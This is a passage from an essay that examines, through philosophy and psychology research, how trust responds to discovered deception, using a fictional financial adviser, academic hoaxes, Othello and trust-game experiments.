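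An adviser might report truthfully for ten years only because he fears that an auditor would catch him lying. Every figure is correct, and he never discusses his motives. His client assumes that he is honest until a mutual friend tells her about the fear. Her belief that he is trustworthy then lapses, because it included the expectation that he would be honest even if nobody was checking. Most of her other beliefs survive. The invented July report left the first client unsure of every figure, but this client can keep using the ten years of correct reports and can rely on the next one as long as the audits continue.

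The relationship would also change if the adviser learned that the client was now counting on his fear. Baier says that people with normal pride who discover that someone is relying on their fear look for ways to use their discretion to become less vulnerable to the threat. The adviser might move the client's savings into investments that auditors seldom examine. She would then need more audits, which would reduce his discretion and give her less reason to call the arrangement trust.

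On Chisholm and Feehan's broad classification, the adviser may have deceived her by knowingly letting her think he was honest. But her belief would have lapsed even if he had never noticed what she thought of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a sexist employer treats his female employees reasonably well because he wants to keep them nearby and daydream about having sex with them. He need not have told them anything false. If they knew his motive, they would deny that he was trustworthy, although Russell Hardin's account seems to imply that he is.

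Baier does not condemn every use of fear. People trust strangers not to rob them partly because there are police, and everyone knows this. An adviser who fears prison but would be honest anyway should pass her test. Cases are harder to judge when neither party knows how much of the good behaviour depends on fear. A client can learn this only if the threat disappears for a while, and by then she may have lost money.

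It can be rational to stay in a relationship that fails the test. Baier thinks a husband and wife can each have sensible reasons to continue one that depends on threats and concealment. She also warns against applying the test too readily, since trust is "a fragile plant" and examining its roots can kill it even when they are healthy. She suggests it may be wiser to test trust only where some distrust already exists, though she admits this is a risky bet on the justice of the system people live in. It is especially risky with a skilled deceiver. The first client had no distrust until January, so she would have had no reason to test her trust while the adviser was deceiving her.

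### Two academic deceptions

Baier worried that her test assesses relationships one at a time, although people trust each other within networks. Levy's *In Trust We Trust* (2022) examines two deceptions that harmed whole networks of academics, and asks whether academics should trust less as a result.

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian sent hoax papers to journals in fields such as gender studies. They wanted to show that these journals would publish absurd work if its politics were acceptable to them. Editors and reviewers believed that the authors were who they claimed to be, meant their arguments and had collected their data. The hoax ended when one of the journals and some reporters tried to confirm an author's identity. By then, journals had accepted seven of the twenty papers, including one about rape culture among dogs, and rejected six.

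People stopped believing at once that these authors were sincere, and journals retracted the papers they had published. It is less clear what to conclude about the fields. Levy points out that editors rejected all the initial submissions without sending them to reviewers, and that the authors succeeded only after rewriting. They made 48 submissions in all, counting each paper once for every journal that received it. Levy also cites an analysis by the sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz, who found that, apart from the papers with invented data, less influential journals were more likely to accept the hoaxes.

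The second deception took place on Twitter, where the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced in July 2020 that an anonymous anthropologist known as @sciencing_bi had died of COVID-19. Followers believed that the anthropologist was a professor of Hopi descent and that Arizona State University had made her teach in person during the pandemic, and many were angry with the university. McLaughlin soon admitted that she had invented the anthropologist, and the followers lost a whole set of beliefs about her, including the belief that she existed.

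Michael Eisen, a geneticist who had publicised the account, said afterwards that he and others should have known. The account had used stock photographs to illustrate its supposed owner's activities, asked for donations through McLaughlin's payment account, and linked to a document connected with McLaughlin's Google account. McLaughlin and the supposed owner had also sometimes answered questions put to each other. Levy suggests that these signs were arguably just as likely if the story was true, since McLaughlin claimed to be the woman's partner and an anonymous professor might well use her as a go-between.

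That seems too generous, because someone running both accounts is more likely to mix them up. But Levy does not need the claim. Suppose one in 1,000 such accounts is fake, and each of the four signs is three times as likely with a fake account as with a real one. If the signs are independent, seeing all four multiplies the odds that an account is fake by 81, from 1:999 to 81:999, a probability of only 7.5%. That might justify asking a question before sending money, but a follower who dismissed every account with these signs would usually be dismissing a real person.

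### Whether to trust less in general

Levy concludes that academics should go on trusting by default. Nobody can check more than a small part of what they learn from others. For example, one paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors. People do monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty, but mostly unconsciously. Levy thinks this leaves trust intact, while deliberate monitoring damages it.

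Levy doubts that academics could become only slightly more careful, because evidence about honesty is usually ambiguous. A person who starts looking for signs of deceit will find them in shyness, confidence and ordinary slips of memory, and each one will make the next more noticeable. An attempt to trust slightly less is therefore likely to end in general distrust. Levy supports this prediction with general research on confirmation bias, not with a test of people who tried to trust slightly less. Editors who check identities or ask for data do not obviously end up distrusting everyone.

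His other reason is that suspicion would fall on the wrong people. McLaughlin had pretended to belong to a disadvantaged group, as had a white chemistry professor who tweeted as an immigrant woman of colour. Others already give the word of real members of such groups less weight than it deserves, a wrong that Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. Looking harder for impostors among them would make this injustice worse.

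One objection is that a deception is evidence about a practice as well as a person. If journals have accepted seven hoaxes, readers have reason to doubt other papers in those journals. Levy considers a version of this objection, in which a network that stays too trusting attracts more and more fraud until nobody can learn from it.

The objection combines how easily a fake paper gets accepted with how many people submit fakes. The hoax is evidence of the first but weak evidence of the second, because the hoaxers had decided in advance to submit fakes. Readers need to know both to judge how far to trust a journal. Suppose a journal cannot tell fake papers from genuine ones and accepts both at the same rate. If one submission in 500 is fake, so is about one published paper in 500, and readers can go on trusting the journal much as before, but they can't if one submission in five is fake. Frauds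 caught by ordinary checks are better evidence of how common fraud is, though they leave out those that nobody catches.

Sometimes the evidence does justify distrusting a whole practice. Predatory journals publish almost anything for a fee, and one of them accepted a paper whose title was a rude request to be taken off its mailing list. Levy agrees that academics have learned to distrust such journals. He also accepts that default trust should end if fraud becomes so common that its harm outweighs the benefits of trusting.

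He replies to the objector that people unconsciously become more vigilant as fraud increases, and that academic networks have many ways of detecting it. However, people can adjust only to the frauds they hear about. Madoff deceived his customers for years, and the regulator failed to stop him even with the information it had. The best remedy may be to improve the checks without asking individuals to be more suspicious. A journal can routinely confirm every author's identity, which accuses nobody and lets reviewers read in good faith. This would not work on Twitter, where some people have good reason to hide their names from their employers.

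### Lies told to protect the truster

In Nozick's example, a family would tell a grandmother that her grandson was well even if he were ill. Suppose that he was ill, that they told her he was well, and that she finds out months later. She had believed that he was well and that the family would tell her if he wasn't. The second belief now lapses, so their good news about him can no longer comfort her. But the lie is not evidence that they don't care about her, and may even be evidence that they do.

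The grandmother can therefore go on trusting her family to look after her while no longer trusting them to tell her bad news. People who think she should forgive them may be imagining a grandmother who asked not to be worried with things she cannot change. Her family did what she wanted, even if she did not know when they were doing it. People who think her family betrayed her may be imagining a grandmother who asked them always to tell her the truth, and whose family decided that her peace of mind mattered more than her wishes.

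Baier's test helps to separate the two cases. In both, the family relies on the grandmother's ignorance, which usually counts against a relationship. But Baier allows that ignorance is sometimes proper, as when citizens trust intelligence officers to keep secrets from them. A grandmother who has asked not to know is in much the same position, and she could learn of the family's general policy without feeling wronged.

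### Lies told to someone else

Desdemona marries Othello without telling her father, Brabantio. *Not Said But Shown* recounts how Iago and a rejected suitor wake him with the news. Brabantio then warns Othello that she has deceived her father and may deceive him too, and Iago later uses the same argument.

The argument assumes that someone who deceives one person is likely to deceive another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Nyquist Potter distinguishes being trustworthy in a particular relationship from being fully trustworthy, which requires a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone. A lie to a third party counts against full trustworthiness. But Karen Jones points out that two people may count on the same person for incompatible things, so that this person has to let one of them down. For example, Desdemona's father expected her to obey him, and Othello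 expected her to marry him.

The reason for the lie matters more than the number of people who heard it. Desdemona deceived her father because she loved Othello, and that love gave her no reason to deceive Othello. A client whose adviser tells her he lied to the tax office to save her money has more reason to worry than Othello had, even though she gained from the lie and may not feel betrayed. Her adviser is willing to lie about money, and next time he may lie to benefit himself at her expense.

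Breaking a promise to a third party can count in someone's favour. Levy gives the example of a man who plans to extort money from vulnerable people and trusts someone to keep the plan secret. If that person reported him, they would betray his trust, but their other friends would have no reason to trust them less.

At the end of *Othello*, Desdemona tells a third party a lie that protects Othello, the truster. When Emilia finds her dying and asks who has killed her, Desdemona answers that she did it herself. Othello takes this as further proof that she was a liar and ignores that she lied for his sake.

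### Deceptions discovered years later

Suppose the client's neighbour learns that her own adviser invented a report in his first year, twenty years ago. She checks the bank's records and finds that every report since then was accurate, including those for several bad years. Her belief that he has always been honest lapses, but she has good reason to believe he is honest now, because he has repeatedly reported losses when he could have hidden them.

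Even so, the adviser has gone on deceiving her by concealing that he invented the report twenty years ago. If he had confessed in the second year, she could have chosen whether to stay. Instead, he let her stay for nineteen more years on the basis of a false belief about him. He might answer that he had changed and would have lost his licence if he had confessed, but a cheat who had not changed would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

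People who agree about all of this can still disagree about whether she should trust him. Suppose he has deceived two clients in the same way, and both now think there is a 99% chance that his next report will be truthful. One stays, because he has become the adviser she thought he was. The other leaves, because he accepted her thanks for his honesty every year, knowing that he had once deceived her. More records wouldn't settle their disagreement, since they already expect the same reports from him. The first thinks trust depends on what he will do next, while the second thinks it also depends on whether he has treated her as someone he owed the truth. The disagreement about the grandmother is easier to resolve, because someone can ask her what she wanted to know.

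## Why trust often survives evidence against it

The client believed the bank's records once she had them. Another client might have read the same records and kept trusting the adviser, supposing that the bank had made a mistake or that the adviser would have a good explanation. People often keep trusting someone despite evidence against them, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault or part of what trust is. Psychologists have found similar persistence in beliefs that have little to do with trust.

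### Interpreting evidence in the trustee's favour

Suppose the August report arrived four days late. A client who distrusted her adviser might have thought he needed the time to make up the figures, while one who trusted him would have assumed he was on holiday. Karen Jones thinks trust regularly has this effect. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says the optimism of trust restricts what people infer about someone's likely actions, and that this "selective interpretation" means they can be fooled. According to Cogley, she compares trust with resentment. Someone who resents her neighbour as a manipulative exploiter has trouble attending to evidence to the contrary.

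Cogley agrees that trust biases people but, as with Othello, he thinks a belief could cause the bias just as an emotion could. The client's general belief that her adviser was a good man could have led her to excuse the late report, even if she felt no particular warmth towards him.

He is probably right, but that doesn't settle whether the client would have been reasonable. It can be reasonable to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of existing beliefs. In the calculation that allowed for skilled cheats, her confidence in December was about 0.978, or odds of 44 to 1 that the adviser was honest. Suppose a cheat is twice as likely as an honest adviser to send a report late. One late report should then halve the odds to 22 to 1, which leaves her confidence at 0.96, so it would be reasonable for her to think he was probably on holiday.

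The client would go wrong if she forgot about each oddity once she had explained it. Six unconnected oddities of this size should divide the odds by 64 and lower her confidence to about 0.41. If she excused them one at a time, starting again from 0.978 each time, her confidence would still be 0.96 after the sixth. Each excuse would be plausible, but she would have overlooked that she needed six of them.

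### The accused friend

Judith Baker described a stronger kind of resistance in a 1987 article. She imagines someone accusing her friend of a crime. She says, in a passage quoted in Nickel's *Trust and Testimony* (2012), that what others regard as evidence against her friend "isn't considered by me as evidence at all". She listens and doesn't repress the facts, but she believes there is an explanation that will clear everything up.

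Keren gives a similar case, in which people accuse a woman of embezzling money that her friend trusted her to distribute to the needy. The friend tends to disbelieve the accusers without weighing evidence of honesty against evidence of theft. Her attitude therefore differs from an ordinary confident belief, such as the belief that the earth is round, which resists doubt because so much evidence supports it.

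Baker thought it could be rational to trust in this way. The easiest defence would be that she knows her friend's character, and that this knowledge outweighs the evidence of guilt. *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* discusses a case that rules out this defence, in which a friend is accused of murder and the evidence as a whole, considered impartially, points to guilt. The article claims that one could still believe the friend, but not that this is likely.

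Baker's attitude is easier to defend in the first week than after a year. Her confidence includes a prediction that her friend or someone else will be able to provide an innocent explanation. An innocent friend may need time to do this. But if the friend has seen all the evidence and offered either no explanation or three conflicting ones, Baker has new evidence that her prediction was wrong.

### Reasons against taking precautions

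Keren explains trust's resistance to evidence with an idea from Joseph Raz's work on authority. On Raz's view, an authoritative command gives a soldier a reason to obey and also a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as his own opinion of the plan. Raz called this second reason preemptive. Keren thinks reasons for trust are also preemptive, because they are reasons against acting out of caution.

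In one of his examples, a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a lot of money in the till. If she turns on a security camera to watch him, she doesn't trust him, even if she believes he is trustworthy. If she only wants a recording for training future staff, he can't complain that she distrusts him. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn the camera on, she doesn't trust him either. To trust him, she has to see a reason not to guard against him.

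Weighing evidence can also be a precaution, since it guards against believing something false. Keren imagines Sandy and Evelyn each convincing a listener of something. Sandy asks him to take her word for it, while Evelyn only means to give him good evidence. He believes both without considering anything else. Evelyn could fairly tell him that he should have looked at all the evidence first, but Sandy could not, because she had invited him to do without it.

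Keren thinks this explains why trust resists evidence. He thinks it also explains why, as Baier warned, examining trust can destroy it, because people who go over their evidence for fear of being let down are already taking a precaution. He also uses it to argue against Jones's comparison of trust with emotions. A parent who hears their child crying may give their trust in the babysitter as a reason to dismiss the evidence and go on watching a show. Someone who is afraid of a dog may forget all her harmless encounters with it, but once reminded of them, she won't give her fear as a reason to ignore them.

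It can be sensible to ignore some of one's own evidence. Trusting a speaker makes people's beliefs less sensitive to their own evidence but more sensitive to the speaker's. Keren thinks that when the speaker knows more, this often leaves them no worse off, and sometimes better off. The adviser knew more than his client, but she could benefit from his knowledge only if he shared it. When he lied about July, she had stopped using her own judgment and got nothing in return.

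Keren also allows that trust can be rational even when the belief it requires is unjustified. A young man may trust his first love to be faithful on little evidence, and this may be rational if their relationship could not flourish without that trust. But Keren denies that such practical benefits can justify believing what a trusted speaker says. The client may have slept better because she trusted the adviser, but her better sleep was not evidence that her savings had grown.

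Keren's account also implies a limit on what trusters may ignore. He describes a captain who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a private. The order gives the sergeant a reason not to take precautions, but he does not trust the private, because that reason does not depend on anything he believes about the man. A truster's reason has to come from believing the trustee trustworthy. The client could therefore give the adviser's honesty as a reason not to investigate a late report, but not as a reason to ignore the July records, because they defeated her belief that he was honest.

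### Not asking the question

Nguyen compares the unquestioning kind of trust to a resolution. Someone who has decided to eat at a restaurant does not reconsider whenever her bank balance changes slightly, though she will if the restaurant catches fire. Because people have limited attention, they settle some questions so they can think about others. Nguyen thinks trust similarly combines a disposition to accept that something will do its job with a disposition to set aside questions about whether it will.

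On this account, the client never weighed the evidence about her adviser, which is different from weighing it and giving too little weight to the unfavourable part. A reason might be strong enough to count against her belief if she were already considering it, but too weak to make her start considering it. Her trust could also survive a mistake by the adviser. Nguyen gives the example of a friend who knows a great deal about films. If he caught the friend in an error about the cast of Ozu's *Late Spring*, he might question that claim but still accept what the friend says about other films. He would stop trusting the friend about films only if he lost his general disposition not to question what the friend says about them.

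This disposition can end without strong evidence. After a driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's good will, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. One crash is weak evidence about other drivers. An anxious person may start questioning someone on almost no evidence, while a calm person may need a great deal.

Requiring a strong reason before questioning someone is reasonable if constant questioning would do more harm than good. But a skilled cheat can keep each irregularity too small to prompt questions. One remedy is to check at fixed times, whether or not anything seems wrong. Comparing one randomly chosen report a year with the bank's records would have given the client only a one in twelve chance of finding the July invention if it was the only one. Comparing the balance at the end of the year would have worked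 better, because an invented gain leaves the reported balance too high unless the adviser later invents a loss to match. Keren would count this check as a precaution and therefore as a limit on the client's trust, but the limit would have been small.

### Hinge trust

In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) argues that the most basic form of trust comes before justified belief. She takes the idea from Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some propositions to hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. One such proposition is that the earth has existed for a very long time. People rely on these propositions when they investigate anything else, so they explain away apparent evidence against the propositions themselves. Coliva compares this to arithmetic. Someone who buys two apples and three pears but finds only four pieces of fruit does not conclude that two and three make four.

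Coliva points out that children trust adults before they can assess anyone's trustworthiness. Otherwise they would never learn a language or any way of checking what people tell them. She calls this unquestioning reliance hinge trust and thinks that trust is nothing more than this, though people may add beliefs about good will or commitment. So, unlike Keren, she denies that trusting someone requires believing that they are trustworthy. She also thinks that people trust by default and can keep trusting despite counterevidence, "at least to a reasonable degree".

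Coliva says there is no quick way to tell when distrust becomes rational, but as a rule of thumb, it may depend on whether someone has betrayed trust repeatedly, on a significant matter, or in circumstances where people would routinely rely on them. One affair may be enough if faithfulness is central to a marriage. An expert who gives wrong information about her own subject in normal conditions gives people reason to stop trusting her on it, but a mistake she makes while drunk does not show that she is unreliable when sober. By this standard, the adviser's one invented report is a serious matter, because he invented it in the ordinary course of his work, about the thing the client relied on him to report.

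Coliva cites Descartes's First Meditation for the view that being let down once, or only occasionally, does not justify distrust. The passage only partly supports this. Descartes first says it is prudent never to trust completely those who have deceived us even once. He then says that his senses may mislead him about small or distant things, but that he still cannot doubt their evidence that he is sitting by the fire.

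Even if Coliva is right about children, an adult can doubt one adviser while relying on her bank, her eyesight and her arithmetic. Coliva accepts this, and says people can go on to assess those they first trusted. They can even give up some hinges, as they gave up the certainty that nobody had ever been to the moon. She also thinks parents hiring a babysitter may sensibly check her references before either trusting or distrusting her. Someone choosing an adviser for her life savings could do the same.

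### Whether friends should believe better of each other

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud argue that good friends sometimes form beliefs about each other that ordinary standards of evidence don't permit. A stranger who hears that a man has treated someone badly may simply believe it, while the man's friend will probably look for a kinder interpretation and be slower to accept the story. Keller and Stroud think this bias is mild and that friends still respond to evidence, but that it can be strong enough that a person cannot always be both a good friend and a good judge of the evidence. Stroud thinks a good friend puts friendship first when the two conflict.

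Warman (2019), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*, defends a limited version of this partiality. He says it can involve looking for evidence that favours one's friends, avoiding evidence that doesn't, and requiring more evidence for an unfavourable belief about a friend than for a favourable one.

Some critics reply that friendship involves love, and that loving people involves trying to know them as they are. A woman who admires her friend for a generosity he doesn't have is not really admiring him. Other critics say that friends have different evidence. She has known him for years, and his denial may be stronger evidence for her than for a stranger, since he could lose the friendship by lying to her. Friendship may also require her to act differently but not to believe differently. She can hear him out, refuse to repeat the story and go with him to the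 police station, while thinking it quite likely that he did it.

The reply about action seems right in many cases, because people can be loyal without persuading themselves of anything. But it will not satisfy a friend who wants to be believed, like the accused woman in Hieronymi's example. The reply about evidence can explain why someone should believe her friend, but it fails once she discovers that he has lied to her. His word was better evidence only because she thought he would not lie to her. Her years of knowing him also count for less, since he may have chosen what she saw.

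Of the habits that Warman describes, avoiding evidence against a friend is riskier than demanding that it be strong. Someone who demands strong evidence still hears the evidence and can notice when it becomes strong enough, but she may never find out what she has missed if she avoids it. Such avoidance would have helped Madoff, because many of his investors trusted him as a friend as well as an adviser.

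### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

People may also keep a belief after accepting that the evidence for it was worthless. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed this in 1975. They asked participants to pick the genuine suicide note from each of 25 pairs. Whatever the answers, they told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10. They then explained that they had decided the scores in advance. Participants told they had done well still rated their performance and ability more highly than those told they had done badly.

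In a second experiment, observers who watched participants receive the false scores and then the explanation also kept their first impressions. A fuller explanation, which described how such impressions persist, removed most of the participants' mistaken views of themselves. Some participants may have reasonably doubted the shorter explanation because it came from people who had just admitted to deceiving them. But the fuller explanation also came from people who had deceived them, so general distrust of the experimenters is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

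Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler replicated the effect in 2007. They found that telling participants that both the test and the score were bogus worked about as well as the fuller explanation. The bank's letter resembled the less effective correction, because the bank told the client that one figure was wrong, but not that the reports were poor evidence of the adviser's honesty.

In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tried a similar experiment with a belief about other people. Participants read two case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Some participants read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and others read the reverse. The experimenters then revealed that they had made up both cases. Participants still tended to believe the connection between risk-taking and success that their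 cases had suggested, especially if they had written an explanation of it.

People may keep believing an explanation after the evidence that prompted it is discredited, because the explanation does not mention that evidence. Someone who has reasoned that bold people act quickly in a fire can still think so after learning that the bold firefighter does not exist. Harman's coherence rule would let her keep the belief unless she thought this reason was no good. But the reason is weak, because if the cases had pointed the other way, she could have reasoned that cautious people avoid fatal mistakes. The client may likewise have explained her good reports by supposing that her adviser was careful and experienced. She may still believe this in February, although she thought of it only to explain reports she no longer trusts.

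Psychologists call a related result the continued influence effect. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message said a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. When people answered questions about the fire, they often still relied on the paint and gas, even if they remembered the correction. They did so less if the messages also gave another cause, such as arson. This may be another reason the July records were more effective than the letter. The records showed the client that the adviser had invented the report, which explained why it had looked so good.

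In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false information still had a small average influence after it was corrected, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if the false information had come from a credible source or been repeated, and better if the same source made the correction. A client who received false reports every month from an adviser she trusted may therefore find them unusually hard to disregard, though a confession from him might help. These studies mostly concern beliefs about events, and corrections might affect beliefs about a person's character differently.

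Saoirse Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Koed Madsen argued in 2020 that it can be reasonable to keep giving some weight to a retracted claim. Someone who hears a claim and then a retraction has two sources that contradict each other, and she may have no reason to think the second is much more reliable. By this argument, a client could reasonably still half believe the July report after the bank's letter, but not after she had seen the records.

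### Weak evidence and decisive discoveries

A truster can often decide whether to resist a piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the trustee were dishonest than if they were honest. The table applies this test to three things the client might learn, using the rough numbers from the earlier calculations and a starting confidence of about 0.98.

| What the client learns | How many times likelier with a cheat | Her confidence afterwards | A reasonable response |
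|---|---|---|---|
| The August report is late | 2 | 0.96 | Keep trusting him, but remember it |
| The bank says the July figure is wrong | 5 | 0.90 | Ask the bank for its records before deciding |
| The records show that someone invented the July report | 200 | 0.18 | Stop believing that he is honest |

Honest advisers sometimes send late reports, and a client who investigated every one would save little work by having an adviser. She can reasonably keep trusting her adviser despite such evidence, as long as she notices when it accumulates. The bank's letter is too serious to dismiss, though it doesn't settle the matter. She can still hope there is a good explanation, but she should find out whether there is one.

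The records are decisive partly because the bank had no apparent reason to mislead her. Othello found Desdemona's handkerchief just as decisive, but Iago had planted it. A discovery should end the belief only if it does not depend on the word of someone who gains from the accusation.

The same standard applies to an innocent explanation, such as that a junior colleague invented the figures. The office's files might support it, but the adviser's word would not be enough, because the client would have to trust him already to accept it. She may still have good reasons to hear him out or treat him kindly, but these are not evidence that he told her the truth.

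People seldom have numbers like these, and someone who wants to keep trusting can usually persuade herself that a discovery is weaker evidence than it looks. It helps to decide beforehand what would change her mind. If the client said in March that an invented report would end her trust, but in January thinks that this one doesn't count, she should ask what she has learned since March that makes it an exception.

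## What happens to trust after deception in experiments

A client may stay with a dishonest adviser despite having every reason to leave. To find out what deceived people do, researchers have lied to volunteers, usually over small sums of money, and observed whether they trusted the liar again. Some researchers ask participants whether they believe the other person is honest, and others ask how much they trust that person. Recording only whether participants take a risk on the other person shows whether they rely on that person, but not why.

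### Lies in a trust game

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) wanted to separate the harm done by a lie from the harm done by the selfish act that goes with it. They recruited 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, to play a game for money with an unseen partner. In each of seven rounds, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back.

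The partner did not exist. The researchers had decided beforehand that he would return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. After each round, participants learned what he had returned, or what he would have returned if they had passed.

Half of the participants also received handwritten notes. Before round 1 the partner wrote that he would return $12, and before round 2 he wrote that he really would this time. The other half saw the same selfish acts without the lies. Before round 3, participants in each half received a promise that he would always return $9, an apology, both or neither. This made eight groups of 30 to 39 people.

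The main measure was reliance, meaning whether participants passed the money. They also rated their trust in the partner after each round, and these ratings closely matched their choices. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it.

The lies worked at first. In round 2, the deceived participants were 35 percentage points more likely to pass than the others. The table shows what happened afterwards. Each figure is a change in the probability of passing, in percentage points, estimated from the researchers' statistical model of the choices.

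| Round | Effect of the earlier lies, with no later message | Effect of a promise, without earlier lies | Effect of a promise after lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |
| Long-term estimate | −37 | 0 | +8 |

In round 3, deceived participants were no less likely to pass than participants whom the partner had exploited without lying to them. A difference appeared later, because his good conduct restored the trust of those he had not lied to but had much less effect on those he had. His projected earnings imply that participants would eventually pass about 89% of the time if he had never lied to them and 52% of the time if he had.

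A promise helped a great deal in round 3, but only from a partner who had not already broken his word. The promise's advantage then shrank because participants could see for themselves that he was returning the money. The apology had no significant effect on either half.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Deceived participants did recover some trust. Those who received no later message passed about 37% of the time in rounds 3 to 6, and in the model this rate eventually rises to 52%. The gap between them and participants whose partner had not lied to them showed no sign of closing, but four rounds are too few to establish that it never would. The long-term gap of 37 points is an extrapolation with a standard error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

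Deceived participants had also lost more money, because the lies persuaded them to pass more often in the first two rounds. Some of their later caution may have been a response to the loss rather than to the lies. The participants who passed most in the early rounds, and so lost most, were quicker to start passing again, which is evidence against this explanation. But the researchers did not control who passed, so these participants may have been more trusting throughout.

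Lying did not pay over the whole game. Averaged over all the groups, the lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for the partner who sent no notes. In the next four rounds he would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. He would still have been ahead after three rounds, but about $3 behind after six.

### Relying on a partner one thinks dishonest

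After the last round, participants rated the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and how much they trusted him. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). The average score was 3.48 among participants who had received no messages and 2.21 among those who had received only the lies. Among participants who received the promise alone before round 3, it was 4.77 for those who had received no earlier lies and 2.65 for those who had, although he had kept the promise five times by the time of the rating.

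These low scores show that a person can resume relying on someone without forming a good opinion of him. Participants who received the lies and later both the promise and the apology passed in about half of rounds 3 to 6, but gave the partner an average score of 2.64 at the end. The scores do not show that deceived participants were unfair to him, since one question asked how honest he had been, and he had lied to them twice.

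On a doxastic view, many of these participants were relying on the partner without trusting him. They had reason to rely on him, because returning $9 was in his interest as long as it led them to keep passing him money. Before round 7 the researchers announced that it would be the last, and passing fell sharply. Participants apparently doubted that he would be generous once he had nothing to gain by it, even though some had his written promise about the last round.

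Two features of the design made recovery easier than it usually is. Participants learned of the partner's good conduct even if they had stopped passing, whereas a client who has left her adviser doesn't hear how he treats his other clients. They also could not change partners. Participants had no history with the partner, and the researchers think that in an established relationship a betrayal might do more damage and an apology might matter more.

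### Apologies, denials and exposed lies

Schweitzer's participants judged someone who had cheated them, but those in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) judged an accusation that did not involve them. Participants imagined hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview with an applicant. The recruiter tells her that people at her last firm say she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version they say she did not know the tax rules, and in another that she did it deliberately. She then either apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

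In a pilot study with 71 students, accusations lowered ratings of an applicant's integrity considerably before anyone offered evidence. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7 after an accusation of deliberate cheating, and from 5.3 to 3.5 after an accusation of ignorance.

The researchers then ran one study with 200 participants who never learned whether the accusation was true, and another with 444 who read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

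| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, with no ruling | Integrity, after a guilty ruling | Willingness to hire her, after a guilty ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| She did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| She cheated deliberately | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| She cheated deliberately | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

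When there was no ruling, apologising worked better for applicants accused of ignorance, and denying worked better for those accused of cheating. A guilty ruling showed that the denials were lies. An applicant who had denied an error made only out of ignorance of the rules then received about the same integrity rating as one who had cheated on purpose. If she had admitted the error, she would have kept most of her reputation. A client might forgive an adviser for copying a figure wrongly, but stop trusting him when she finds that he lied about it.

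Kim and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory by Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer about how people judge character. People assume that only a skilled person can perform well, while anyone can have a bad day, so they treat one success as good evidence of competence and one failure as weak evidence against it. They weigh evidence of honesty the opposite way, because they assume that dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them but honest people never cheat. A single dishonest act therefore outweighs many honest ones. In the client's calculation, too, an invented report lowered the odds of honesty much more than any good report could raise them.

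An apology for cheating confirms that the applicant cheated, so it does little for her perceived integrity. Participants who knew that she had cheated rated her integrity equally low whether she apologised or lied about it, but they were much more willing to hire her if she apologised. Perhaps the apology persuaded them that she would behave better in future, though not that she was a better person. The evidence for this is weak, because participants were about as unwilling to take risks on her, or to give her important work, whichever response she had made.

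The study measured beliefs and stated intentions, and nobody had deceived the participants, so we can't safely infer from it how a client would treat an adviser who had lied to her for months. But other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Denial and Empathy*, which reviews several such studies, reports that trust erodes more after failures of integrity than after failures of competence, and that neither silence nor an apology works well after a failure of integrity.

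The apologies in the two experiments differed. Kim's applicant promised that the error would not happen again, whereas Schweitzer's team tested a promise separately from the apology and found that the promise was what restored trust, at least among participants who hadn't been lied to. The apology in their experiment also did not mention the lies, offer an explanation or return any money, so a fuller one might have restored more trust. In a study of 298 people in the United States, Rhodes, Yamaguchi and Clarke (2025) found that organisations' apologies restored more trust when they went beyond a basic statement of regret and referred to achieving something better or preventing further harm.

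Apologies have a clearer effect on forgiveness. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a meta-analysis of 87 articles, found that they promote forgiveness and reduce aggression and revenge. But forgiving someone does not require trusting him. The client could accept the adviser's apology, give up any wish to see him punished, and still move her savings to another firm.

### What can restore trust when good conduct was faked

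*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that apologies, compensation and structural changes restore trust by making the cause of the violation look unlikely to recur. On this model, repair adds new evidence without removing the old. The adviser still invented the July report, but the new evidence can change what the client should expect from him now.

Suppose she has learned that he invented the report himself, and she thinks there is a 0.20 probability that he has since reformed. His next action should raise her confidence only if a reformed adviser would be more likely to take it than an unreformed one. These probabilities are also invented, and each row starts again from 0.20.

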